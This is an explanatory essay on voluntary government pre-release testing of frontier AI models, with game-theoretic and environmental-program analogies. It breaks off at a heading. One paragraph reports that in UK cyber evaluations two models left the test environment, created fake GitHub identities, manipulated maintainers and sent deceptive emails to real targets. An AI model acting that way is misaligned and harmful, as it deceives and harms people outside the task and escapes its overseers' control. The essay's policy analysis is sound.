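# Do voluntary agreements to test AI models with governments before release hold up when some developers stay out?

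## What are voluntary pre-deployment testing agreements, and who takes part?

Under a voluntary pre-deployment testing agreement, an AI developer lets a government body examine a new model before the public can use it, though no law requires it to. These agreements cover the most capable general-purpose systems, which the industry calls frontier models. A fairly small group of companies builds them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI and Meta in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China.

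The two most important government evaluators are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, was renamed CAISI in 2025, and was called CAISSI in November 2026. UK AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Both try to find out what a new model could help malicious users do, ideally while the developer still has time to change it.

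### What an evaluator does with an unreleased model

Developers normally release commercial models with safeguards. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and often add separate programs, called classifiers, that screen what users type and what the model produces. When a model refuses an evaluator's request, the evaluator learns little about what it could do for someone who had found a way around the refusal. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST's May 2026 announcement of its newest agreements.

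Evaluators can also test the safeguards. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*, Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, mentioned both testing the company's frontier models and assessing safeguards. The first measures what a model can do without safeguards, and the second measures how hard it is to get the same help from the finished product.

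CAISI concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to allow government safety checks* (2026). In practice, it tests whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, or give real help to someone trying to make a pathogen or a toxic agent. These tests cover a narrow set of national security risks, so a model could pass them and still treat job applicants unfairly or give bad medical advice.

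Government testers can get frontier models without key safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot. In July 2026, UK AISI ran cybersecurity evaluations on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, deliberately giving the models internet access and switching off key cyber classifiers. The models then took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. They created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, manipulated maintainers of real software projects and sent deceptive emails. UK AISI attributed the actions to a few connected behaviors, but its researchers did not fully understand why the models had left the intended test environment for real targets. Testing a model without its safeguards can therefore be dangerous as well as informative.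 Nolan does not say whether either model was still unreleased at the time.

The findings go to the developer and to other parts of the government. NIST says the purposes of the agreements include "voluntary product improvements" and helping the government understand what AI can do and how the United States compares with its competitors. Evaluators from other agencies may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. The public learns much less. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, but the announcement named none of those models.

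Nothing NIST has announced about the agreements gives CAISI the power to stop a release. If evaluators find something alarming, they can tell the developer and the rest of the government, but the developer decides what to do with the model. Other parts of the government have powers that CAISI lacks. In June 2026, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, citing national security, according to Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026). Reuters does not connect that order with the testing agreement, but a developer deciding what to share with evaluators probably would.

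### From promises to agreements

The agreements grew out of much looser promises. In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House. A news report from the time, *Meta, Google, and OpenAI promise the White House they’ll develop AI responsibly*, mentions investment in cybersecurity and a watermarking system for AI output. The companies also promised to let outside experts test their systems before release, but did not commit to giving any particular government body access.

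At the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, several governments and leading developers agreed that governments should have a part in testing new models. Britain set up its AI safety institute after the summit, and the US institute dates from the same year. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. This group was broader than any before it and included a Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, but its members committed to less. Each company promised to publish its own framework for handling severe risks, and none had to give a government an unreleased model.

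OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first US testing agreements in August 2024 (MeriTalk), each with what was then the AI Safety Institute. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which set out what two parties intend and usually create no legal duties. The institute kept testing models through a change of US president, a new name and an expected shift in purpose from AI safety to speeding up AI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

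On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also said it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that these two partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs." Neither NIST nor the spokesperson explained which terms had changed, so the 2026 versions may differ a good deal from the 2024 ones.

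UK AISI has also had access to American companies' models. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Telegraph newspaper, reports that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI before release, and that it had dropped the request by October 2026. Neither the companies nor the president's representatives immediately responded to questions about the report. If this is right, the US government was able to interrupt the arrangement just by asking, even though the developers and UK AISI were willing to take part.

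### The executive order of June 2026 and the August framework

CAISI makes its agreements with one company at a time. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a second, more general route to testing. The testing provisions are in section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

That section gave officials 60 days to produce two things. One was a classified benchmarking process to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models and set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are over the line, after consulting other officials. The other was a voluntary framework, worked out with developers, through which a company could do the following:

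- ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the company plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days in the middle item end when selected partners receive the model, and the public launch may come later, although many accounts shorten this to "30 days before release". Under an earlier draft, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described on 20 May, companies would have shared models at least 90 days before *public* release. The final order is clearly lighter, since a minimum of 90 days became a maximum of 30, but the two periods end at different events, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading.

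The order also states that nothing in its testing section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Congress could still pass such a requirement, and agencies keep any powers they already have under other laws.

Under the order, the Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security lead the work, while the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role. The order's threshold depends only on cyber capability. A model with worrying knowledge of biology but mediocre hacking skills would presumably fall below it, though CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements.

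The White House declared the framework complete by the deadline and went through it with companies on 4 August, but has kept the text private, so what outsiders know of it comes from people who were briefed. Several of them told Axios, for its *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, that a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. Closed-source means that the developer keeps the model's inner workings to itself, which excludes open models. The framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". A month later, one source told Axios, for another *Scoop* (2026), that the government was more or less relying on companies to recognise when they were making a new frontier model.

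According to the same briefings, the model would stay in a high-security environment during the 30 days, with detailed logs of who had access to it. Officials from various parts of the administration would carry out the review, with no single office in charge. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, since testers may learn little about the eventual product from a half-trained model. But a serious finding would then arrive near the launch date, when the developer has the most to lose from a delay.

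Axios reports that employees "would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would cover internal deployment, the use of an unreleased model inside the company that built it, which many governance proposals have ignored. It would also burden companies whose engineers work with their newest model every day. But Axios' wording is second-hand, and the actual term could be more modest.

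It is unclear how this route fits with CAISI's agreements. People familiar with the plans expected the framework to mirror the evaluations already under way, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. But *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework's tests only as cybersecurity assessments, a narrower scope than CAISI's. Axios found that in September companies still did not know how to approach the government or who would review their models.

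### Who takes part

Nolan reports that the companies at the August meeting, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the framework. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, adds Microsoft to the list. Each company that agreed can still decline to use the framework for any given model.

In June 2026, Meta was the only major US developer without a CAISI agreement, and it told Reuters, "we hope to sign the agreement soon". As of early December, neither Meta nor the government appears to have announced a signature. Meta may have signed quietly, or it may consider the agreement replaced by the August framework.

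The last US arrangement in the table is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, a separate set of voluntary safety commitments. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the six signatories. The accord was still voluntary in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Developer | CAISI testing agreement | August 2026 framework (text not public) | September 2026 accord | Example of UK AISI testing |
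|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2024, later renegotiated | Agreed | Signed | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 |
| Anthropic | August 2024, later renegotiated | Agreed | Signed | Mythos 5, July 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2026 | Agreed (Google) | Signed (Google) | |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | Agreed | Not a signatory | |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | May 2026 | Not public | Signed | |
| Meta | None announced | Agreed | Signed | |
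| Nvidia | None announced | Agreed | Signed | |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | None announced | Outside its scope | Not signatories | |

UK AISI's dealings with developers may well be more extensive than the blank cells suggest. The US columns are more reliable, but they show only that a company joined. There is little public information about which models each company has submitted, in what condition, or for how many days.

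### What "universal" and "holding up" mean

Whether everyone takes part depends on who counts as everyone, and people who argue about universal participation often have different groups in mind.

Full participation, in its narrowest sense, means that all US frontier developers take part. The CAISI agreements come close to that standard, though Meta is conspicuously absent. The count depends on which companies qualify as frontier developers. Nvidia builds models as well as chips, and Amazon was one of the seven companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, but neither appears in CAISI's May 2026 announcement.

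If all frontier developers worldwide are counted, participation is far from complete. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy said the August framework "was never going to be the right tool" for the leading Chinese models. Another source told Axios that the framework works on companies that want the US government's favor. A laboratory in Beijing or Hangzhou has little reason to seek that favor.

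The most demanding meaning is that every capable model goes through testing, including open-weight ones. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, anyone can download. The developer cannot recall the parameters once they are out, so only a test before release could keep a dangerous capability from spreading. Getting every company to join would not ensure that all capable models are tested, because the August framework leaves out open-weight models. An American developer could sign every agreement in the table and still publish an open-weight model that no government evaluator had seen.

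"Holding up" needs the same care, since an agreement can survive for years without doing much. Four tests help to separate survival from success:

1. Members stay. Companies keep taking part when the government changes, when a launch is urgent, and when a rival remains outside.
2. Access is real. Evaluators get the model that matters, with safeguards off where necessary and enough time to work.
3. Findings change releases. A bad result leads at least sometimes to a fix, a delay or a restriction.
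4. Outcomes beat those without the agreement. Fewer dangerous capabilities reach the public than would have if nobody had signed.

The tests further down the list are harder to apply. Anyone can check that OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed in their agreements since August 2024, through a change of president and a renegotiation, although staying takes little effort if the duties are light. CAISI's figure of more than 40 evaluations is some evidence of access, but it counts a two-day look at a finished product the same as a month spent testing one without safeguards. Outsiders usually can't judge whether findings change releases, because they don't learn what the evaluators reported or what the developer then did.

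Outcomes are even harder to judge, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the agreement. Developers test their own models too, and might have found and fixed the same fault without the government's help. A fault that CAISI catches in one company's model may also appear a few months later in an open-weight model from a company that never signed an agreement. In that case the agreement would have delayed the problem by some months, and its value would depend on what people did in that time.

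## Why would a developer sign when its rivals need not?

A developer that signs a testing agreement takes on work and possible delays that its rivals can avoid. It has to prepare a version of the model with fewer safeguards, have its engineers answer evaluators' questions, and perhaps hold back a release for weeks. Five developers have still signed with CAISI, presumably because they expect to gain something or to avoid something worse.

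Since the 1990s, economists have studied why a profit-seeking firm would join a voluntary program and accept duties that the law does not impose. Most of this work covers polluting industries. Brau and Carraro (2011) list the usual answers in *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets*. A greener reputation can bring in customers, joining can head off costlier regulation, regulators may offer technical or financial help, and members can share information and innovations.

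These motives have different consequences when there is a holdout, a firm that could join but does not. The holdout misses any benefit that goes only to members, but it shares in any benefit to the whole industry without having to submit its models for testing.

### One firm's accident and everyone's reputation

Outsiders often can't tell a careful firm from a careless one, so an accident at one company can damage the others' reputations. In 2002 the management researchers Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett called this a "reputation commons", by analogy with shared resources such as fisheries, which any user can help to ruin.

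Barnett and King (2008) tested the idea on the US chemical industry in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Dave Buzelli, then a vice president at Dow Chemical, said the leak made clear that "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt". The industry's trade association responded with a safety and environmental program called Responsible Care and required every member to take part from 1990.

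Barnett and King studied 735 firms with chemical operations and 92 accidents, excluding Bhopal, that injured or killed someone between 1980 and 2000. Over the five days after an accident, the share price of the firm responsible fell by about 1% on average. Accidents did more damage to other firms' share prices after Bhopal, and less once Responsible Care existed. That later decline could be due to fading memories of Bhopal rather than the program. But Barnett and King also found signs that the program reduced the damage that accidents at member firms did to the rest of the industry, which fading memories explain less easily.

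AI developers are plausibly in the same position. If one company's model helped someone carry out a serious attack, the rules that followed would probably bind all of them, so each developer has a reason to want the others' models tested. It has much less reason to volunteer its own, because it would benefit from a calmer public whether or not it took part. Economists call it free riding when a firm benefits from others' participation without sharing the burden.

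A better reputation also does not require better conduct. Barnett and King cite earlier studies in which Responsible Care members cut their pollution no faster than other firms, although the industry still benefited from the program.

### Rewards that only members get

Free riding matters less when a program's members share a benefit that outsiders can't have. The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash compare such programs to clubs. The benefit is often the program's good reputation: members can advertise that they belong, and customers, investors or officials who care about membership can reward them.

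Governments can also create the reward themselves. Innes and Sam (2008) describe Performance Track, a US Environmental Protection Agency program that offered participants less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits. The agency deliberately made another of its programs neutral, so that a company would get no extra scrutiny for staying out and no relief for joining.

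Membership can also tell outsiders that a firm is better than its rivals, but only under fairly strict conditions, which Barnett and King take from the economics of signaling:

- joining must cost too much for poor performers;
- good performers must gain more than they spend;
- someone credible, usually an outside auditor, must check that members comply;
- outsiders must be able to reward or punish individual firms.

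The AI testing agreements meet these conditions only in part. CAISI is a credible outsider, but nothing public suggests that a company has to do well in its tests to sign or to stay. Customers can't easily favor tested models, since CAISI did not name those models in its announcement. The more likely rewards are less visible. Evaluators with access to classified knowledge may find a flaw that the developer missed, and the developer may earn some goodwill from a government that buys its products and can restrict its exports.

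*The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* provides some evidence from the chemical industry on which motive matters more. It uses ten years of data to test whether firms took part to gain a benefit reserved for participants or to sustain an institution that helped everyone. The data fit the second explanation. So some firms will apparently support a program even when others benefit without joining, and the economics of regulatory threats offers an explanation of when.

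### Signing to avoid a law

A regulatory threat is the chance, as firms see it, that a mandatory rule will follow if a voluntary program fails. In the research review *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, Segerson (2018) reports that several scholars think voluntary approaches work best when backed by a strong threat.

Much of this work builds on a model in Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997). In the basic version, a regulator and a single firm negotiate how much pollution the firm will cut. Both know that legislation may follow if they fail to agree.

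Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, set out a related model in convenient symbols. Let *q* be the effort that the agreement demands and *C(q)* its cost to the firm. Let *q\** be the effort that a law would demand, and *p* the probability that the law passes if there is no agreement. A firm that has done nothing so far will accept the agreement if

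*C(q) ≤ p × C(q\*)*

The right-hand side is the expected cost of refusing. The regulator has a limit too. If *U(q)* is the net benefit to society and *γ(p)* is what the regulator spends on getting the law through, it will accept if

*U(q) ≥ p × U(q\*) − γ(p)*

The firm's condition sets the maximum value of *q*, and the regulator's sets the minimum. Both sides can expect to do better under any agreement within that range than by leaving the decision to the legislature.

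Both limits rise as the law becomes more likely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that *C(q)* is *q²*, that *U(q)* is *20q − q²*, and that getting a law through costs the regulator nothing. The best level for society, which the law would require, is then 10. If the law has a 50% chance of passing, the firm will accept anything up to about 7.1, and the regulator will settle for as little as 2.9. With an 80% chance the range is 5.5 to 8.9, and with a 15% chance it is 0.8 to 3.9. The level they agree on within the range depends on bargaining power. It will be near the bottom if the firm negotiates well and near the top if the regulator does.

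Segerson and Miceli also conclude that a more probable law usually leads to a stricter agreement. If the law is probable enough, the agreement can reach the best level for society, but it may not. With a single firm, some mutually beneficial agreement always exists. Even when the threat of a law is weak, there is still an agreement, but it requires very little. A developer's signature is therefore weak evidence of how much it has agreed to do.

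A firm can weaken the threat of legislation before talks begin. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the regulator can raise *p*, the chance that the law passes, by putting effort into the legislation. If a firm cleans up a little on its own beforehand, a law has less left to achieve, so the regulator makes less effort, *p* falls, and the eventual agreement is weaker. Society ends up worse off than if the firm had done nothing in advance. But if the regulator can affect the strictness of the law and not its chance of passing, early self-regulation makes no difference to welfare. If the first version better describes AI, the safety frameworks promised in Seoul could have made later testing agreements weaker, though there is no direct evidence that they did.

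Glachant (2004) considers a polluter that lobbies the legislature threatening to regulate it, and a voluntary agreement that is not legally binding. Under those assumptions, the agreement never cuts pollution to the level that is best for society. It can still do better than a law, because lobbying would distort the law too.

### Agreements that survive some free riding

When there are several firms, each would like the others to satisfy the government. Segerson and Miceli find that this can make an agreement less likely, but Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, conclude that it doesn't make one impossible.

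Their simplest example has two identical firms, each emitting 10 units of pollution and earning $100. The government wants total emissions of 16. If the firms don't meet that target voluntarily, it will impose a tax of $4 a unit, under which each firm would emit 8 units and earn $64 after tax. If both volunteer, each cuts to 8 and earns $96. If only one volunteers, it has to cut to 6 and earns $84, while the other still emits 10 and earns $100.

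A firm does better by free riding if its rival volunteers ($100 versus $96), but by volunteering if its rival refuses ($84 versus $64). So one firm does all the work. It would rather be the free rider, but it keeps volunteering because leaving would trigger the tax.

The same logic works for any number of identical firms. The participation threshold is the smallest number of volunteers for whom taking part is at least as good as paying the tax. In the only stable outcome that meets the target, exactly that many firms join. If fewer volunteered, they would do better to pay the tax, and if more did, one could leave without ending the agreement. Full participation is therefore stable only if a single departure would end the agreement.

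Free riding is possible here because the threatened tax would cost firms more than the pollution cuts alone. If the government threatened only to require the same cuts without a tax, the target could be met voluntarily only if every firm joined, and the firms would gain nothing by volunteering.

With a tougher target, zero participation is also stable. If the government wants total emissions of 12, a lone volunteer would have to cut to 2 units and would earn $36, the same as under the tax, so no firm has a reason to go first. Dawson and Segerson suggest that firms would probably settle on the outcome with a volunteer, since nobody is worse off there and somebody is better off. That may be optimistic for firms that can't coordinate. *Voluntary-threat Approaches To Reduce Ambient Water Pollution* (Suter, Segerson and colleagues, 2010) reports laboratory experiments on similar policies, in which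 the severity of the threatened tax and the chance to communicate were critical to the result.

In this model, when one firm free rides on an emissions target, the others can make up for it by cutting more. AI developers can't do the same, because one developer's tests can't replace another's. If four companies gave evaluators twice as much time, nobody would know any more about the fifth company's model. Enough signatures might persuade officials to stop pushing for a law, and the agreement could then last for years while the free rider's models remained untested.

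### An illustrative example with six developers

In this example with invented numbers, six identical developers each decide whether to sign a testing agreement. Signing costs a developer 4, whether or not a mandatory rule follows. If at least five sign, the government is satisfied and imposes no rule. If fewer sign, there is a 0.5 probability of a rule that costs every developer 20, so its expected cost is 10 each.

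| Number of signers | Expected cost to each signer | Expected cost to each holdout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 |
| 1 to 4 | 14 | 10 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | – |

An agreement with five signers and one free rider is stable because any developer that switched would be worse off. Leaving would raise a signer's cost from 4 to an expected 10, and joining would raise the free rider's cost from 0 to 4.

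Six signers are not stable, because any one of them could leave, see the other five keep the rule away, and save 4.

Having no signers is also stable. A developer that signed alone would face an expected cost of 14 instead of 10, and the same goes for the second, third and fourth to sign. Signing lowers a developer's expected cost only when four others have already signed. The industry can therefore get stuck at zero signers, with a total expected cost of 60, although five signers would bring that down to 20. Companies could avoid this with a promise that takes effect only once five of them have made it.

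Suppose the probability of a rule falls to 0.15, so that its expected cost is 3. Each of the five signers would rather risk that than pay 4, so the agreement collapses and the only stable outcome is no signers. The break-even probability is 4 divided by 20, or 0.2. All five stay as the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.2, so steady membership is poor evidence that the threat is still strong.

Competition makes the agreement more fragile. Suppose signing means a 30-day review before release, and a developer that skips it gains market share worth *g* before any rule could arrive. A signer that leaves now expects a net cost of 10 − *g*, so it stays only if *g* is 6 or less. With a gain of 3, an agreement with five signers is still stable, and the free rider does even better than before. With a gain of 7, the expected cost of leaving is only 3, and the agreement collapses even though the threat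 of a rule is unchanged. For the agreement to hold, the probability of a rule has to be at least (4 + *g*)/20, so a gain of 3 raises the minimum from 0.2 to 0.35.

A members-only reward has the opposite effect. If signers receive something worth more than 4 + *g* that holdouts can't get, every developer will want to sign regardless of what the others do. All six then take part, and the government doesn't need a threat.

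### Safety pledges in an AI race

A few researchers have modeled AI development directly. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy others who are doing well rather than work out the best strategy.

In one model, two developers race over many rounds toward a large prize. In each round, a developer can work safely, which lowers its payoff and moves it forward at normal speed, or cut corners, which avoids that loss and moves it forward *s* times as fast. But a winner that cut corners risks a disaster that wipes out its gains.

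Without pledges, the result depends on the probability of disaster and on *s*, the number of times faster development goes when developers cut corners. If the probability is below 1 − 1/*s*, cutting corners is better for the developers both individually and together. If it is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), developers work safely even without pledges. In between, they would all be better off working safely, but competition pushes them to cut corners. When *s* is 1.5, this dilemma covers disaster probabilities from about 0.33 to 0.78.

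One remedy is to punish developers who cut corners. Han and colleagues, who explored sanctions and rewards in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), point out that blanket punishment can also suppress risk-taking where the danger is low and all developers would gain from moving faster. Regulators would need to know how dangerous a technology is to target the punishment, and they usually don't know this early on.

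In the 2021 model, developers can instead pledge, before the race begins, to work safely. The pledge takes effect only if both make it. If one then breaks it, either its rival or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A rival that does so also loses some speed. Nobody punishes a developer that refuses to pledge. Even so, Han and colleagues find that the pledges increase safe development in the dilemma range and do not suppress risk-taking where the danger is low.

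When developers enforce the pledges themselves, a conditional strategy largely explains why they would sign. A developer following it pledges, works safely with rivals that also pledge, and punishes those that pledge and then cheat. It cuts corners against rivals that refuse to pledge, so they gain no head start by refusing. If punishment hurts cheaters too little relative to what the punisher gives up, some developers do well by pledging and then cheating.

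Today's testing agreements seem to lack both parts of this mechanism. NIST has announced no penalty for a company that signs and then withholds a model, and no signer is known to have made its participation conditional on its rivals'. A developer that stays out keeps whatever advantage it gains by skipping the tests.

The model also leaves out the public. A disaster wipes out the reckless winner's gains but harms nobody else, so when Han and colleagues describe risk-taking as collectively preferred, they are counting only the developers. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), an overview of the team's work, acknowledges that its models allow only completely safe or completely unsafe behavior. Real developers have options in between, such as giving government testers a model two days before launch.

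### Unequal firms, repeated dealings and foreign rivals

Dawson and Segerson assume identical firms, but AI developers differ widely. In the example of six developers and a 0.5 chance of a rule, if the rule would cost one small laboratory only 6, its expected cost is 3, so it would not pay 4 to avoid the rule. A large developer facing a cost of 40 would stay in the agreement even if the chance of a rule fell to 0.15, provided that its departure would end the agreement. Inequality among developers can thus make an agreement more stable, with the largest companies sustaining it.

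Environmental agreements have a similar problem. Dawson and Segerson quote a European survey that found a high degree of free riding by small and medium-sized firms when trade associations ran the agreement. The concern there was less the extra pollution than whether the agreements would survive. With AI, the harm done by non-signers might matter more than the agreement's survival, because a small laboratory's model could be as dangerous as a large company's, whereas a small polluter usually emits little. A count of signatures would not reveal that danger.

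Differences between firms also affect the terms of an agreement. In *A bargaining model of voluntary environmental agreements*, Manzini and Mariotti (2002) derive a "toughest firm principle", under which the firm most opposed to environmental control essentially determines the outcome when a regulator negotiates with several firms. If that holds for AI, a single framework negotiated with the whole industry would reflect the wishes of the most reluctant developer. CAISI may avoid this by signing with one company at a time, although each company could still demand the lightest terms a rival had obtained.

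The six-developer example also treats signing as one decision, whereas a real developer decides what to hand over for each new model. Repetition can encourage cooperation, since a company that skips one review may be treated less favorably when it next wants a contract or an export license. But it can also weaken the threat of regulation. If companies hand over a little less each time and no rule follows, they will reasonably conclude that none is coming. Developers would struggle to discipline one another instead, because sanctions by an industry group may violate antitrust law. For that reason, according to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, effective programs use pressure groups or the threat of government regulation to help discipline their members.

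Foreign rivals are probably the most serious omission. The threat of an American rule matters only to companies that American law can reach, so a Chinese laboratory with little business in the United States risks almost nothing by refusing.

Such a rival also changes the calculation for American companies. Suppose it takes business worth *h* from any developer that waits for a review. Signing then costs 4 + *h*, but a mandatory rule with the same wait would cost 20 + *h*. If the chance of a rule is 0.5, and a developer that leaves gains nothing at the expense of other American developers, the five signers stay as long as *h* is no more than 12. The threat of a law can therefore keep them in the agreement despite considerable foreign competition, but that competition also gives legislators a reason not to pass one. If the chance drops to 0.3, the signers stay only if *h* is no more than just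 under 3.

Damage to an industry's reputation can spread across borders more easily than a legal threat can. The accident that frightened the American chemical industry happened in India, and a disaster involving a Chinese model could lead to new rules even for American developers that had submitted every model for government testing.

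## Which firms join voluntary programs, and how does that distort the evidence?

Firms that join a voluntary program usually differed from their rivals before they joined. They may already have been cleaner, under more pressure from regulators, or bigger. These differences, which researchers call selection effects, make voluntary programs hard to evaluate, because a comparison of members with non-members reflects both the earlier differences and anything the program achieved.

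Voluntary programs can attract firms that already perform well or firms that perform badly. A firm that already does what the program asks can join with little effort. For example, a chemical plant with new filters on order can pledge to cut its emissions and receive a certificate without changing its plans. But a firm with a poor record may benefit more from the label. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, describes membership as a form of insurance. A company that follows its industry's standard practices can argue in court that it was not willfully negligent, even if it pollutes more than most, and that defense is most useful to companies that expect lawsuits. Economists call it adverse selection when worse performers are more likely to join.

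Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, attracted some large and fairly clean firms, but Lenox reports that dirtier firms were generally more likely to join.

### How a useless program can look effective

Suppose ten plants each emit 100 tons of a chemical a year. Four have already scheduled new equipment that will cut their emissions to 60 tons, and emissions at the other six will fall gradually to 90. The government then launches a program that asks members to promise a reduction, offers them no help and changes nobody's plans. Three of the four plants that scheduled new equipment join, because their existing plans already fulfill the promise. One of the other six joins for the publicity.

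| | Plants | Average emissions before | Average emissions after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 4 | 100 tons | 67.5 tons | 32.5% |
| Non-members | 6 | 100 tons | 85 tons | 15% |

Members improve more than twice as fast as nonmembers, although the program did nothing. An analyst who knew which plants had ordered new equipment would see this, because plants with new equipment cut 40% and plants without it cut 10%, whether or not they joined. But public data rarely include equipment orders.

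Adverse selection can create the same illusion. A plant that normally emits 100 tons a year emits 130 in a bad year, gets hostile press and joins a program to repair its image. When it returns to normal the next year, the program appears to have cut its emissions by 23%.

Comparing levels of pollution instead of changes can mislead the other way. If the dirtiest firms join, members may still pollute more than non-members even after the program has cut their emissions substantially.

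### Does the threat of expulsion keep bad firms out?

A program that expels members for doing nothing should attract fewer firms that plan to do nothing, because they would gain little from a label they would soon lose. In 2003, Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash looked for this pattern by comparing four trade-association programs, using a sample of more than 4,000 US firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries.

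According to Lenox, firms that polluted more tended to join at least one of the programs, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. Unlike the less successful programs, those that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that did not comply.

Lenox does not say which program was which, but Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* shows how differently trade associations treated members that fell short. The National Association of Chemical Distributors suspended several companies for missing its first self-assessment deadline in 1992. It terminated three memberships in 1995 and nine more after companies refused the on-site outside audits it began requiring in 1998. The American Chemistry Council, which ran Responsible Care, maintained that it had never expelled a member, though some firms reportedly resigned under pressure to improve. The textile manufacturers' association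 left its code optional, and about a third of its members adopted it.

Four programs are too few to show that expulsion made the difference, and Lenox and Nash offered it only as a conjecture. The chemical distributors, for instance, also faced pressure from their suppliers, the chemical manufacturers, who had to check how distributors handled their products. A careless distributor therefore risked losing business whatever its trade association did. An association also has to find out which members are failing before it can expel them, and several of these programs barely tried.

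### The 33/50 program and who joined it

Studies of the 33/50 program, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched in 1991, show how much the choice of method matters. The program aimed to cut releases and transfers of 17 highly toxic chemicals from their 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995.

Firms that joined the program did not have to set a numerical target and faced no penalty for dropping out, according to Vidovic and Khanna (2011) in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* They received good publicity, certificates and a chance to share technical information. About 1,300 companies joined, and they accounted for over 60% of the 1988 emissions. The EPA announced that the program had reached its 50% goal in 1994, a year early.

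Researchers could check this success because another law required manufacturing plants to report their toxic emissions each year to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. This gave researchers the same kind of data for members and non-members.

In *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* (Resources, 1994), Seema Arora and Timothy Cason found that 1,100 of the more than 7,000 firms in their sample had joined the program. Big firms and firms that released a lot of pollution in total were more likely to join. But in some circumstances, firms that released a lot per dollar of sales were less likely to, probably because changing their processes would have cost them more.

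The EPA's own efforts also affected participation, which reached 60% among the 555 companies it invited first and consulted extensively, but stayed below 15% among the roughly 6,000 it invited later and had little contact with.

Arora and Cason (1996), in *Why Do Firms Volunteer to Exceed Environmental Regulations?*, considered the program promising because the firms with the most to cut were the most likely to join. This does suggest the program had potential, but it also means that members and non-members were very different from the start, which makes it harder to tell what the program achieved.

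### Credit for earlier reductions

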